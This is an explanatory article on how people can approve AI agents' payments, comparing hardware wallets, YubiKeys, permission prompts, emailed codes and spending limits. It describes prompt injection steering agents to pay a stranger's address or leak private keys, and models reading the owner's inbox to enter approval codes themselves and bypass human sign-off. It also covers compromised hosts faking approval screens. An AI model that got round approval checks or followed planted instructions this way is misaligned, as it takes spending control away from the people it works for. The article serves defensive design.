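# Approving AI Agent Transactions on a Hardware Device with Its Own Screen

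## What a signature proves and what an approval adds

AI agents are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks such as reading mail, looking things up, filling in forms and, increasingly, preparing payments. Hardware approval keeps a person in charge of the last step. The agent prepares the transaction on an ordinary computer, phone or server (the host). A separate device holds the secret key that makes the transaction valid. It shows the transaction on its own screen and signs only after someone presses a button or touches that screen. Cryptocurrency owners have used such devices, called hardware wallets, for years, and banks have given customers hand-held readers that work in a similar way. The designers of both had to account for malware on the host. An agent adds a program that the host's owner installed on purpose and that routinely reads untrusted text and acts on it.

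Suppose a small firm asks its agent to pay a supplier 500 USDC, a digital token that tracks the US dollar. The agent prepares a payment in the right token and amount, but to an address that does not belong to the supplier. The model may have copied the address from the wrong invoice or made one up, or an attacker may have caused the error. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) includes both mistakes and attacks in its threat model. An agent may hallucinate an action that nobody requested. Text planted in an email or a web page may redirect it, an attack known as prompt injection. An attacker may also put instructions in the description of a tool, which the agent reads to learn how the tool works. These cases all look the same to the firm because each produces a well-formed payment with one wrong field.

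### From payment to digest to signature

On Ethereum, one of the blockchains that carry USDC, the agent's software starts by filling in a transaction: a sequence number, a fee limit, a destination, an amount of Ethereum's own currency and a data field. USDC is a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that keeps a table of balances, so the destination is that program rather than the supplier, and the amount of Ethereum's own currency is zero. The payment instruction is in the data field. Its first four bytes select a function, here "transfer", and the bytes after them hold the recipient's address and the number 500,000,000, because the contract records amounts in millionths of a dollar. The firm cares about the recipient and the amount, but hardly anyone can read them by eye in this encoded form.

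The software then packs the fields into one string of bytes and computes a digest, a short fingerprint of fixed length. The Ethereum library documented on docs.rs returns it as a 256-bit "signing hash". Changing one character of the recipient's address produces a completely different digest, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second transaction with the same digest. A device usually signs the digest, and nobody can read the payment from it.

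Last, the signing algorithm combines the digest with the private key to produce a signature. Computers on the network recompute the digest from the transaction they received and check the signature against it. If the signature is valid, they move the money, and no one can reverse the payment afterwards.

A signature is binding in a strong sense because it is valid only for this recipient, this amount and this sequence number. It proves that someone or something applied the key to that digest. It does not show who started the computation, what was on the screen, or whether anybody was looking at it. The signatures on the payment to the supplier and the payment to the stranger would be equally valid.

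Even when a person does look, their signature is weak evidence of what they understood. Qin and Duan (2026), in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, surveyed 50 wallet users, three quarters of whom had more than a year's experience. 78% said they check the token amount and 71% the recipient's address, which is mildly encouraging for the firm in the example. But 64% placed their trust mainly in a familiar interface or brand, and only 32% relied on contract data they could verify. In a second study, 30 people looked at simulated signing screens and chose to sign or refuse. Going by the reported percentages, 12 of them signed a phishing request and 14 signed a harmless login, a negligible difference in a group that small. Participants refused often, but they didn't reliably tell the harmful request from the harmless one. Nobody had money at stake, which may have made them more careless or more suspicious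 than usual. The screens were also partly to blame. In a larger experiment with 128 people, Qin and Duan found that plain-language explanations made participants better at spotting the risky requests.

### Two places for the key

There are two sensible ways to divide the work between agent and person, and they fail differently.

If the device holds the only key, the agent can only propose payments. Even if it drafts many to the wrong address, none goes through until the person approves it on the device. An attacker who takes over the host can likewise only propose payments. This protection depends on a single approval, though, so anyone who can unlock the device and press its button can spend everything.

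Alternatively, the agent can hold its own key, and the person's device adds a second signature. A smart contract or payment service enforces the rule that both signatures must be present. A thief with the device then also needs the agent's key, and if the money goes to the stranger, anyone can see from the record that the agent's key and the person's device each signed the payment. But this arrangement depends on that rule. If the agent's key can change the rule without the device, the second signature adds no real protection. Owners may also want a spending limit below which the agent's key is enough, in which case the device protects only payments above the limit.

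In both arrangements, the person's device has to show the recipient's address and wait for approval. Moving a key into hardware does not by itself make the device do this.

### What each part of the device contributes

The device's secure element, a tamper-resistant chip, stores the key and signs internally, so the key never leaves the chip. Sambrook and Sovio describe how instructions in an email made OpenClaw, a widely used agent framework, leak private keys in under five minutes. Software storage, even a good password vault, at some point puts the raw key into ordinary memory, where a program with enough access can copy it.

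But the chip signs whatever reaches it through a valid session. Sambrook and Sovio studied this case, where an agent may use a hardware-held key by itself, and describe it as a "confused deputy", a component with full authority that acts on someone else's request. In their tests with three models that follow injected instructions, the attacks succeeded in 18.1% of 144 trials without further checks, and in none with several layers of checks in front of the hardware. The reliable check compared digests: a person registers the digest of the intended document before the agent reads anything, and the system will not sign a document with a different digest. A second check, in which a language model judged whether the request matched the person's intent, approved a substitute document in all 60 trials where the attacker gave that document a plausible file name. If nobody had registered a digest,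 the system had to ask a human. The firm could in principle register its payment to the supplier in advance, but an Ethereum digest also covers the sequence number and the fee, so the firm would have to settle those in advance too.

A person asked to approve a transaction relies on the screen. A trusted display is one whose content the host can neither draw nor alter. Under the test in *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026), an attacker must not be able to show the person a request that falsely appears to come from the device, whether by covering the screen or by imitating it. With a trusted display alone, the person would see the stranger's address, but the payment could still go through without their approval if software on the host could give it instead.

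Physical confirmation prevents that because it requires an input, such as a button wired to the device, that software on the host can neither operate nor simulate. Pressing the button shows that the person agreed, but not what they agreed to. If the host draws the screen, it can display the supplier's address while sending the stranger's address to the chip, and the person's genuine press then authorizes the theft. The display and the button protect the person only when used together, and only if the chip signs the same data that the display shows.

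Attestation is a signature, backed by the manufacturer, which proves that a key was generated inside a genuine device. A bank or payment service needs this proof because it cannot tell from a public key alone whether the key came from a device or from a program imitating one. Attestation can also show whether the owner can extract the key. Many hardware wallets give the owner a recovery phrase in case the device is lost, and any software can rebuild the key from that phrase. An owner tired of pressing buttons can therefore give the phrase to the agent, after which a valid signature no longer implies that anyone pressed a button. Attestation proves nothing about a particular payment, and the Ethereum network does not check it.

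### Reaching a server through an untrusted computer

Careful software might not be able to do all this without a second device. *A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication* (Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer, 2015) identifies exactly when a person can communicate securely with a remote server through a computer that an attacker controls.

The model has four parties: a person, the computer, the server and, optionally, a trusted device. The person has no direct connection to the server. They can send, receive, compare, join and split messages, and make up random values, but they cannot do cryptography in their head. The model puts no limit on human memory, so its negative results hold even for a person who forgets nothing.

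Without a device, and without a secret agreed beforehand, the case is hopeless. The argument is short, and Breckenridge and colleagues restate it for the approval of agent actions:

1. Everything the person sees comes from the computer, and so does everything the server receives.
2. The computer can therefore run an imitation of the person. It knows all that the person has been shown, and the person's part in the procedure is no secret.
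3. The computer has the imitation approve the payment to the stranger, and shows the real person nothing.
4. The server receives the same messages that an honest approval would have produced. Since it must accept the honest approval, it accepts this one as well.

No cleverness in the procedure gets around this, because the imitation follows the procedure too.

One way around this is for the person and the server to share secret codes in advance. For example, the firm might have a printed sheet on which a random code stands for "pay the supplier 500 USDC". The server can decode it, but the computer that carries it cannot, and so cannot replace it with the code for a different instruction. Each code works only once. Basin and colleagues consider such protocols of little practical interest, and point out that people would normally read the codes off a sheet, which already counts as a trusted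 device in their model.

The other solution is the device itself. Basin and colleagues prove that a person who starts with no secret can have a secure channel to the server in exactly two situations. Either the device can show the person something and the person has some route to the server, or the person can enter something into the device and the device has some route to the server. In both cases, the route may pass through the compromised computer. A sheet of codes meets the first condition, but it covers only the messages printed on it. To authenticate a message of their own, such as a payment of any amount to any address, the person needs a device that can both take in and give out data.

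One of their examples resembles a hardware wallet. A small device with a display is connected to the user's computer and shares a key with the server. The user types a message into the computer, which forwards it to the device. The device shows the message and a short code computed from the message and the key. If the message is correct, the user types the code into the computer, which sends the message and code to the server. The server recomputes the code and checks that it matches. In the 500 USDC example, the user types the supplier's address, but the computer forwards the stranger's. The user sees the stranger's address on the device and does not type the code, which the computer cannot calculate without the key. Tamarin, a program that automatically checks security protocols, confirmed that the scheme authenticates the message. The scheme does not keep the message confidential, since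 the computer sees everything.

This example applies less directly to an agent than it seems to. The person in the model never makes a mistake when comparing, unlike the wallet users above. In *Modeling human errors in security protocols*, Basin, Radomirović and Schmid (2016) later considered people who do make mistakes. A bigger problem is that the user in the example composed the message and so knew what to expect on the screen. When the agent composes it, the person needs to know the supplier's address from another source. If the only copy is in an invoice open on the host, an attacker who controls the host can alter the invoice too, and the two addresses will match.

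Breckenridge and colleagues adapt the theory to this situation. The attacker chooses the message, and a scheme is secure if the service accepts an approval only when the person was shown a request for exactly that message and agreed to it. They also drop the assumption that device and server share a key from the start. They prove that the link between person and device and the link between device and service must each resist imitation. A good screen and button can secure the first link, but the second needs something like attestation, so a trustworthy device alone is not enough. Their proofs assume unbreakable cryptography and leave out human behavior. An approval in their sense proves that a person agreed, but they say it is not "evidence of due attention".

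### Five questions for any approval scheme

Products in this field describe themselves in similar words, so it helps to put the same questions to each of them:

1. Who holds the key? If the host has a usable copy, the agent can pay the stranger and the remaining questions hardly matter.
2. Who draws the screen? The person can only refuse the stranger's address if it reaches their eyes, and a screen under the host's control can go on showing the supplier's.
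3. What exactly does the signature cover? It may cover the full payment, shown in readable form. It may cover a digest whose content the person never saw, or only a login, as in ordinary use of WebAuthn, the web standard for security keys.
4. Can anyone give the input without the person? An agent that can read the inbox can read an emailed code, and software can simulate a tap on some touchscreens. A physical button is much harder, though Breckenridge and colleagues have to assume that nobody has rigged up a motor to press it.
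5. What can a third party verify afterwards? From the blockchain alone, an auditor learns that the key signed the payment to the stranger. If the key is attested and cannot leave the device, and the auditor knows how the device behaves, the record can also show that the address was on a trusted screen when someone pressed the button. Whether that person compared it with the supplier's address is not something any of these devices records.

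## Software confirmation by prompt, emailed code or spending limit

The firm in the example can ask for a person's approval without buying a device, and many agents that handle money work this way. The host can show a prompt and wait for a click. A payment service can email a code that someone has to enter. Or the owner can set a spending limit in advance and let the key sign smaller transactions automatically. Products often combine these designs. For example, Circle, the company behind USDC, offers wallets for agents that use both emailed codes and spending limits.

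### A prompt on the agent's host

A language model cannot run anything by itself. It writes a request to call a tool, and the program around it, usually called a harness, carries the request out. A permission prompt sits between the two. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the arrangement in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, when the user reviews actions by hand:

1. The model requests an action, such as running a command or changing a file.
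2. The harness compares the request with its list of allowed actions. Reading a file passes without a question, and users can add rules of their own.
3. If no rule allows the action, the harness pauses and displays the request.
4. The user approves or refuses. The harness then runs the action or tells the model that it may not.

A payment tool can require approval through the same kind of prompt. How much the prompt tells the firm depends on where its text comes from. If the harness prints the call itself, the firm sees the stranger's address. If it prints the model's summary, the firm may see "pay the supplier 500 USDC", which is exactly what it asked for. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), 15 language models acted as approvers. They refused 30% of bad requests when shown the agent's description and 98% when shown text generated from the actual call.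 These approvers were not people, and with the fuller text they also refused 16% of the harmless requests, mostly because of placeholder text in the test material. Still, the 30% figure is easy to explain, because an approver can't object to an incorrect field that the description leaves out.

Even an accurate prompt depends on the host computer, which draws the text, receives the click and runs the payment software. Breckenridge and colleagues point out that the approval is just a signal from code on that computer. Harnesses restrict what the agent can reach, often effectively, but the prompt's security depends on those restrictions.

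### How closely people read prompts

People who see many prompts may stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. The best current figures come from coding, where users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic reported 93% a few months earlier.

This number alone is weak evidence of whether users pay attention. Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, and a careful reader should approve those. If 3 requests in 100 are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of all requests, the same share as someone who rejects three at random without reading any.

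Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a larger task. Users evidently push back when a question seems worth reading. But they may reject a plan only because they want the work done differently, so the gap between 39% and 3% isn't a reliable measure of how carefully users check either.

In a controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, a single prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, so any approval was a miss. Approving the command had no effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

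This result also calls for caution, because the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and they worked in a prepared environment where a mistake would have no consequences for them. The decline over a session could reflect fatigue, or the testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. At the firm, a bookkeeper who approves a few payments a week has less reason to click by reflex than a programmer who sees hundreds of prompts. But a bad payment may be harder to spot than a dangerous command, which can look dangerous, because the stranger's address looks like any other address.

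Users' settings may be more revealing than their clicks, because users who turn prompts off don't see them at all. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

An attacker can also exploit fatigue, because a compromised agent can keep sending requests until the person approves one. Sambrook and Sovio discuss this as a separate attack and concede that their prototype does not limit how many requests reach the person.

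Anthropic has responded by asking people for approval less often. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a mode in March in which a separate model reviews actions in place of the user. This mode has been the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans since August 14. The reviewing model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the tester study and did no worse late in a session than early on. This evidence comes from Anthropic and concerns its own product, and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

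A reviewing model would help little with the payment to the stranger. Anthropic shows its reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, to keep the agent from talking it into a bad decision. If the user never named a particular target, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. The firm wrote "pay the supplier", and the address appears only in the agent's call, so the reviewer can either approve the payment without verifying the address or ask the firm.

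### A code sent by email

An emailed code moves part of the decision off the host, to a service that the agent does not control. At Circle it works like this:

1. Someone starts a login with the owner's email address, and Circle emails a one-time code to that address.
2. Whoever enters the code on the command line opens a session that lasts 28 days.
3. During the session the agent can send payments. Circle checks each one against the wallet's spending policy and rejects any that break it. Nobody has to enter a code for a payment.
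4. To change the policy, someone submits the new limits and Circle emails another code. The change takes effect once somebody enters it.

So the code approves only a login or a change to the agent's payment rules, never a payment itself. This is easy to overlook because people are used to bank codes that each approve one particular transfer.

Entering an emailed code shows that somebody could read the inbox. In the example, the agent can read it too, because the firm gave it access to find the invoices. In tests by Breckenridge and colleagues, nine of ten models with access to the owner's email got past the approval in at least one run. Circle added a warning to its documentation after the researchers reported this to the company.

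In May 2026 Circle noted in neutral terms that an agent with access to the inbox could log in on the owner's behalf and perform all wallet operations. By October it was telling owners never to give an agent unrestricted access to their email, and to enter the code themselves. Circle's service cannot verify who typed the code. Breckenridge and colleagues call the advice sensible, but note that it leaves it to the owner to keep the agent out of the inbox.

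Circle also instructs agents, in its *Skill* on spending policies, to confirm new limits with the user before requesting them. A well-behaved model will probably comply, which may prevent honest mistakes. But this safeguard depends on the model following the instruction, and an agent that has gone wrong is the least likely to do so.

If only the firm can read the inbox, the code is much better evidence that a person took part, but still weak evidence of what they agreed to. Unless the email states the new limits, the owner has to trust the host's description of what the code is for.

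### A key that signs within a limit

The firm's first attempt to pay 500 USDC from such a wallet would fail, because Circle allows only 100 USDC a month when the owner has set no limit. To allow the payment, the firm has to set four caps: per transaction, per day, per week and per month. It might choose 500 USDC for the first three and 2,000 USDC for the month, and confirm them with a code.

After that, the agent can pay 500 USDC to either the supplier or the stranger, and Circle will accept the payment. The caps don't ensure that any payment is correct, but they limit the firm's loss to 2,000 USDC a month if every payment goes to the wrong address.

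Circle also lets the owner list the addresses that may receive transfers on a given blockchain, and it rejects transfers to any others. If only the supplier is on the list, the payment to the stranger fails even if nobody notices it. The firm must enter the right address and update the list when a supplier changes wallets, which is a chore for a business with many suppliers.

These rules apply only to requests that pass through Circle. On Ethereum and similar networks, an owner can give another address an allowance, which lets it withdraw tokens up to a set amount. When the agent requests an allowance, Circle counts the full amount against the limit. But setting a policy does not cancel existing allowances, and their holders can withdraw without Circle checking. Ledger's tools for agents also have spending limits, but are used with a hardware wallet.

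The key is well protected because Circle splits it into two shares, both of which are needed to produce a signature, and the agent sees neither. But the agent still gets a signature whenever it requests one within the limits.

### A protected key that signs for an agent

Sambrook and Sovio designed a system around this gap between protecting a key and controlling its use. Their August 2026 architecture keeps the signing key in a hardware keystore, such as the security chip in a computer or a smart card, and places four layers of software checks in front of it. They built it for signing files, code changes and emails. Adapted to the firm's payment, it would work roughly as follows:

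1. Registration comes before any work. The owner registers the agent and the keystore with each other and lists the tools that the agent may use.
2. Each conversation gets a short-lived session. It stores the user's request word for word, and the agent cannot alter it later. The session also has an expiry time and a maximum number of signatures, which in the tests were 300 seconds and 15.
3. Fixed rules check that the tool is on the list and that the session has signatures left. The software makes the digest comparison here, if the owner registered a digest, and flags sessions in which the agent has fetched a web page.
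4. A language model compares the user's request with a few facts about the proposed signature, such as the file's name and size. It does not see the agent's explanation. If the model is unsure, if the session carries a flag or if nobody registered a digest, the request goes to a person.
5. The hardware signs, and returns only the signature.

The agent paying the stranger is registered, is using a permitted tool, and has more signatures available than it needs. If it read the address from an invoice in a local folder, the session isn't flagged either, because the system treats local files as under the owner's control. The language model's check also passes, because the user asked for a payment and the agent is making one. Without a registered digest, the last defense is a request for human approval, which is itself a software prompt with the weaknesses described above.

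In the 144 trials mentioned earlier, keeping the private key in a hardware keystore prevented its theft but not its misuse. In 36 of them, planted instructions told the agent to read out a private key stored in an ordinary file, and by the reported percentages it did so in 8. The attack failed every time when the key was in the keystore, because there was no file to read. The other 108 trials tested attempts to get the wrong document signed. Even with the key behind the keystore interface, 18 attempts succeeded when the software checks were off, and none succeeded when the checks were on and a digest was registered.

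The results for unregistered documents should be read with more caution. In one set of trials the judging model approved every request, so only the referral to a person stopped the attacks. However, no person took part, so the request timed out in the attack trials, which the system treats as a refusal, and the test program approved the requests automatically in the harmless trials. The reported attack success rate of zero therefore shows that the system reliably asked for approval, but not how a tired bookkeeper would have answered.

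Sambrook and Sovio prefer to avoid the question by registering the intended action in advance. For a payment, they suggest committing the amount and recipient before the agent opens the invoice. On Ethereum, the software could compare just those two fields, so the firm would not have to fix the rest of the transaction beforehand. If the firm took the address from its contract with the supplier, the stranger's address would not match. A recipient list at Circle does something similar for every payment to that supplier.

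Such a rule works only if the agent cannot change or bypass it. In this design the agent cannot access the tools that set the rules, though the authors assume that the host's operating system is sound. They also warn against making the same key available to ordinary programs on the host, because an agent able to run commands could then obtain signatures without any checks.

### The case for software

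Software is still the sensible choice for many actions. Users have nothing to buy, carry or replace, and a company can correct a badly worded prompt for all of them in a day.

Software confirmation is also fast. In the test gateway Kodathala and colleagues built between the agent and its tools, handling a request that needs approval took 3.5 milliseconds, excluding network delay and the person's response time. Sambrook and Sovio measured about 10 milliseconds for their fixed checks with a software stand-in for the keystore and about 350 with a real security chip. The judging model added another second. These delays are small compared with the time a person needs to read and decide. Spending limits save more time by letting some payments through without asking, which is why they appeal to anyone whose agent makes many small payments.

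A computer screen also has room for detail. Kodathala and colleagues compared a full display of each action with one that showed only payee and amount. A simulated approver with assumed error rates let through 6% of attacks with the full display and 20% with the short one. The difference came from actions such as emails, where the harm can be in the text or in an extra recipient. A plain USDC transfer has little to show beyond payee and amount. It would help the firm to see context, such as the supplier's saved address next to the new one, the invoice, or a note that the firm has never paid this address before. Software with access to the payment history can supply all of that.

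A confirmation on the host may be enough if the host has not been compromised. In experiments by Kodathala and colleagues, a second device added no measurable protection over a confirmation that trusted software drew on the host, but the experiments never compromised the host's screen. The result therefore applies to an agent that copies the wrong address, but not to malware or an agent that gains control of the computer. A phone approval app is one way to move the confirmation off the host without buying new hardware.

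### The five questions applied to the payment

The table takes the 500 USDC payment through each design. The last column uses Sambrook and Sovio's keystore, adapted to payments.

| Question | Prompt on the host | Emailed code at Circle | Key that signs under set rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the key? | Often software on the host, where the agent may be able to reach it | Two shares, neither visible to the agent | The hardware keystore, from which the agent can request signatures |
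| Who draws the screen? | The host | Nobody shows the payment | Nobody, if the rules allow the payment; otherwise software shows a request |
| What does the approval cover? | One call, provided the harness runs the call it displayed | A login or a change of limits | Whatever the owner registered in advance |
| Can anyone give the input without the person? | Software that controls the host | Anyone who can read the inbox | Within the rules, no input is necessary |
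| What can a third party verify? | That the key signed; the click leaves at most an entry in the host's own log | That the wallet signed, but not who entered the code | That the key signed; the prototype's log has no protection against tampering |

None of the three leaves evidence that a person saw the stranger's address. A prompt at least gives the firm a chance to see it, if the harness prints the real call and somebody compares the address with a copy from another source. With the emailed code, the firm's last decision may have been weeks earlier, when it raised the monthly cap. Of the measures here, only a list of permitted recipients stops the payment without anyone having to check it at the time, but at Circle an emailed code is enough to change that list.

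## YubiKey approval, where the key has no screen

Security keys require a physical touch, which an AI agent can't provide even if it can read codes emailed to the firm's inbox. The best-known security key is the YubiKey, made by the Swedish company Yubico. It plugs into a USB port or taps against a phone, and it has a chip that stores keys, a contact that responds to touch, and no screen. Companies have mostly bought YubiKeys to protect logins, but in 2026 Yubico also began promoting them for approving the actions of AI agents.

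If Circle required a YubiKey touch instead of its emailed code, an agent could not raise its own spending cap without a person's help. But a person who touches the key to approve a payment has to read the payment details on another screen.

### What the key signs

YubiKeys follow FIDO2, which combines two standards. The first, W3C's *Web Authentication* (WebAuthn), defines how a website requests a signature through the browser. The second, CTAP, defines how the browser passes that request to the key. CTAP comes from the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that works to replace passwords.

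When the firm registers a YubiKey with a service, the key creates a new key pair for that service alone. It hands over the public half, with an attestation if the service wants one. Angelogianni, Politis and Xenakis (2021), in *How many FIDO protocols are needed?*, go through the registration messages field by field, and a later login uses many of the same fields:

1. The service sends a challenge, normally a random number that it uses only once, so that nobody can reuse an old signature.
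2. The browser writes a short record called the client data. It contains the challenge and the origin, meaning the address of the website that made the request. The browser computes a hash (a digest) of this record and sends it to the key, together with the service's identifier.
3. The key waits for a touch. The service can also ask for user verification, which means a PIN or a fingerprint.
4. The key signs the hash along with some data of its own, including flags that record whether someone touched it and whether it verified the user.
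5. The browser returns the signature and the client data. The service checks the challenge, the origin, the flags and the signature.

Security keys protect well against phishing because the signature covers the origin. An uncompromised browser records the address it is actually visiting, so a lookalike site cannot obtain a signature that the real site would accept. But the browser runs on the host, and software that controls the host can put any origin in the record.

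Most YubiKey owners also type their PIN on the host. In CTAP 2.3, published in February, the FIDO Alliance (2026) reserves the term "built-in" user verification for methods such as a fingerprint reader on the key or an input with a secure connection to it, so a PIN typed on the host does not count. A compromised host can record the PIN the first time someone types it and supply it again later, which leaves the touch as the only step the host cannot perform.

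### A payment inside the challenge

The key does not know or care whether a challenge is random, so a service can compute one from the action that it wants approved. Thales, a French technology company, documents this formula for its login products:

challenge = SHA256(nonce | scheme | transaction-details)

SHA256 is a standard hash function, the nonce is a fresh random number, and the scheme is a label for the method. Thales notes that the method works with every FIDO key because the result looks like any other challenge.

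Suppose a payment service holds the firm's wallet key and uses it only after the firm touches its YubiKey. The agent submits a payment of 500 USDC to the stranger's address. The service computes a challenge from that amount and address, the firm touches the YubiKey to sign it, and the service checks the signature before it pays. The signature is tied to that amount and address, so if somebody changes the recipient after the touch, the challenge no longer matches and the signature fails the check.

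The key cannot show the firm what it is approving, though. A YubiKey blinks when it needs a touch, and it blinks the same way for a payment to the supplier, a payment to the stranger or a login. It receives a hash of a record that contains a hash of the payment, and nobody can recover the payment details from either hash. A screen alone would not help, because the key would have little to display except the name of the service.

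This may not matter if the host is not compromised, because the service's web page shows the stranger's address, the firm has a chance to notice it, and the agent cannot touch the key. But a compromised host can show the supplier's address while sending the key the challenge for the transaction to the stranger's address.

An attacker may be able to get a payment approved without faking a payment page. If the bookkeeper uses the same YubiKey to log in to email, malware on the host can wait for a login, start a payment to the stranger in the background and send the key the payment challenge first. The key blinks and the bookkeeper touches it, unknowingly approving the payment. The login seems to hang, then the key blinks again and a second touch completes the login.

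### A description on a second device

Yubico's design with IBM and Auth0, a company that manages logins for other businesses, tries to tell the person what they are approving. Naveen Kaul of IBM Consulting co-wrote the post that presented it in March 2026. In outline:

1. An agent on IBM's watsonx platform proposes an action.
2. A policy engine lets routine actions through and holds back risky ones. The post's examples include transfers above a set amount and transactions with new counterparties.
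3. Auth0 sends a request to the responsible person by a separate route, using a standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication. The request describes the action, for instance "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X."
4. The person reviews the request and touches their YubiKey.

The second step could already help the firm, because the stranger's address is new to it. The third can supply the display that the YubiKey lacks, but only if several conditions are met.

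First, the request must appear on a device that the host does not control. If the bookkeeper opens it in a browser on the agent's computer, it still appears on the untrusted screen, even though it was sent by a separate route.

As with a prompt on the host, the description also has to come from the payment, not from what the agent says about it. A description like the one in the post might fail even if Auth0 writes it, because it gives a vendor's name but not an address. If the name comes from the agent's request, the payment to the stranger will also read "500 USDC to the supplier". The service needs to show the address, or look up its owner in records that the agent cannot edit.

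Finally, the touch has to approve the request that the person just read. The simplest way is to tap the YubiKey against the phone that shows the request, so that the phone passes the challenge to the key. If the key stays plugged into the host, a compromised host can give it the challenge for a different request. For example, two payments may be waiting, one to the supplier and one to the stranger. The bookkeeper reads both on the phone and touches the key to approve only the first, but the host has given the key the challenge for the second, so the touch approves the payment to the stranger.

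The post does not say which device shows the request, who writes the description, or what exactly the key signs, but it claims that the approval "cannot be replayed or remotely manipulated". A fresh challenge rules out replay. Whether anyone can manipulate the approval depends on those missing details. If they are handled correctly, the person is relying on the phone's screen, and the approval is about as trustworthy as the phone.

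### Role Delegation Tokens

In the same month, Yubico (2026) announced a second product with Delinea, a company that controls access to corporate systems. It uses a Role Delegation Token, a message that a person signs with a YubiKey to approve an action within a stated scope. When an agent reaches a sensitive step, such as releasing new code to customers, Delinea's platform pauses the work until it receives a signed token.

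This division of labor makes sense because, as Yubico's product chief Albert Biketi says in the announcement, a hardware signature achieves little if nothing enforces it, and software enforcement alone does not show that a human was present. Yubico and Delinea planned to offer the integration to early customers from the second quarter of 2026.

In a separate post, Yubico claims that the token also ties the approval to the agent's "execution context". If the environment changes or the scope widens between approval and execution, the system is supposed to detect this and require authorization again. This would help if, for example, a person approved running a script and the agent edited it before running it, because a signature over the script's name would still be valid.

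Neither text lists a token's fields, defines the execution context, or explains how someone reads a token before touching the key. The check for changes is therefore a company claim for now, and outsiders can't tell how much it would catch. The same post announces special YubiKeys for ChatGPT accounts. These usefully protect the account login, but they don't approve anything an agent does afterwards.

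### What firmware 5.8 added

The third product is firmware 5.8, new software that runs inside the key. Yubico (2026) released it on July 21 and described it as a foundation for "dynamic verification of human intent". Yubico's technical documentation, *5.8 Firmware Specifics*, lists "agentic approval" in a heading, alongside payments, document signing and digital wallets, but none of the five functions below that heading is specific to agents.

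The most relevant of them is a signing extension called previewSign. In an ordinary WebAuthn signature, the payment is part of a challenge inside a login response. With previewSign, the key signs only the message, with nothing added by the browser or the key. This lets the firm sign a payment order that other software can check without supporting WebAuthn. The extension uses a separate credential that can't be used to log in, so nobody can pass off a login signature as a signed document.

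However, a signature without those additions lacks the origin and the flag that records a touch. Anyone checking it needs another way to confirm that the key required a touch, such as from the conditions under which the key was created. The extension is also a preview that Yubico expects to change. It produces a type of signature that ordinary Ethereum accounts do not use, so it could not sign the firm's USDC transfer directly. A payment service or a smart contract would have to accept the signature as an approval.

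Two other functions support Secure Payment Confirmation, a web standard that lets a customer confirm a payment on a shop's website with a credential from their bank. According to the documentation, an authenticator can recognize such a credential and show a payment icon or a warning. A YubiKey has no screen to show either. In practice, the browser displays the payment on the host's screen.

One of the remaining two functions generates keys that outsiders cannot link to each other, and the other derives encryption keys when someone creates a credential. Both may be useful to digital wallet developers, but neither affects whether the firm sees the stranger's address.

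Yubico's *Beyond the login*, a post for developers, presents agent approval as something they could build, with a mandatory touch before an agent alters a production database. This is a fair description of the firmware, which gives developers a better way to obtain signatures but leaves it to them to show people what they are signing.

### What a touch proves

Tech Times went further in its coverage of the release. Its article, which the FIDO Alliance carried on its website, said a touch proves that "a human consciously authorized that specific action, right now". Much of this claim is correct.

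"Right now" holds up well. The service issues a fresh challenge for each request, so the signature must be newer than the challenge.

"A human" is also reasonable. Software on the host cannot trigger the touch contact, and the private key cannot leave the chip, barring flaws like those researchers have found in some security-key chips. So somebody was physically at the key, which rules out an agent acting alone or a remote thief. The touch does not show who that person was, though a PIN narrows it down somewhat and a fingerprint narrows it further.

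The signature covers "that specific action" if the service computed the challenge from the action. But the person may have meant to approve a different payment, because a compromised host may have shown them one. The formal security proofs for FIDO2 are sound, but they do not cover this case. As Breckenridge and colleagues note, they treat the user's approval as a one-bit gesture, a bare yes, and exclude compromised computers altogether.

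The signature alone cannot support the remaining claim, "consciously authorized". The bookkeeper who touched the key to read email consciously authorized only the login, but the resulting signature is identical to one from a careful approval.

This also weakens the promise of "non-repudiation" (that an approver cannot later deny having approved) in the post about IBM and Auth0. If the payment goes to the stranger, the bookkeeper can say that the screen showed the supplier's address, and an investigator cannot tell from the signature whether that is true. Other evidence could settle the question, such as a record from an uncompromised phone that displayed the request.

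Still, an audit record of this kind is much better than a log entry recording that someone clicked "approve". Airlock's *Transaction Approval with FIDO2*, the manual for a login product, describes how to keep one. If the administrator turns on the right option, the software saves the signature, the transaction details, the nonce, the challenge data and a value that the key added while signing. Anyone with the public key can recompute the challenge and verify the signature long afterwards. The firm could prove which payment the key approved, and the payment service could not substitute another without detection. Proving that the key was a genuine device also requires the administrator to set up the attestation check before anyone registers a key.

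A YubiKey therefore protects well against an agent that tries to approve its own payments on an otherwise healthy computer, which may well be the most common problem. It offers little protection against a computer that shows the user false information.

### Attempts to put the text on the key

Standards writers have known about the missing display from the start. One of the FIDO Alliance's first specifications, the Universal Authentication Framework (UAF) of 2014, included a feature called transaction confirmation. The service sends a text, the authenticator shows it on a display, and the signature covers a hash of the text. An authenticator with its own secure display could prove what it had shown. But UAF saw only limited use, according to Angelogianni and colleagues, while FIDO2 succeeded by working through web browsers.

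The first version of WebAuthn included the same idea in two optional extensions. According to IANA's official register of WebAuthn extensions, *Web Authentication (WebAuthn)*, txAuthSimple let a service specify a prompt for display on a trusted device. The second extension, txAuthGeneric, allowed other content, such as images. Either would have let a key with a screen show "500 USDC" and the stranger's address.

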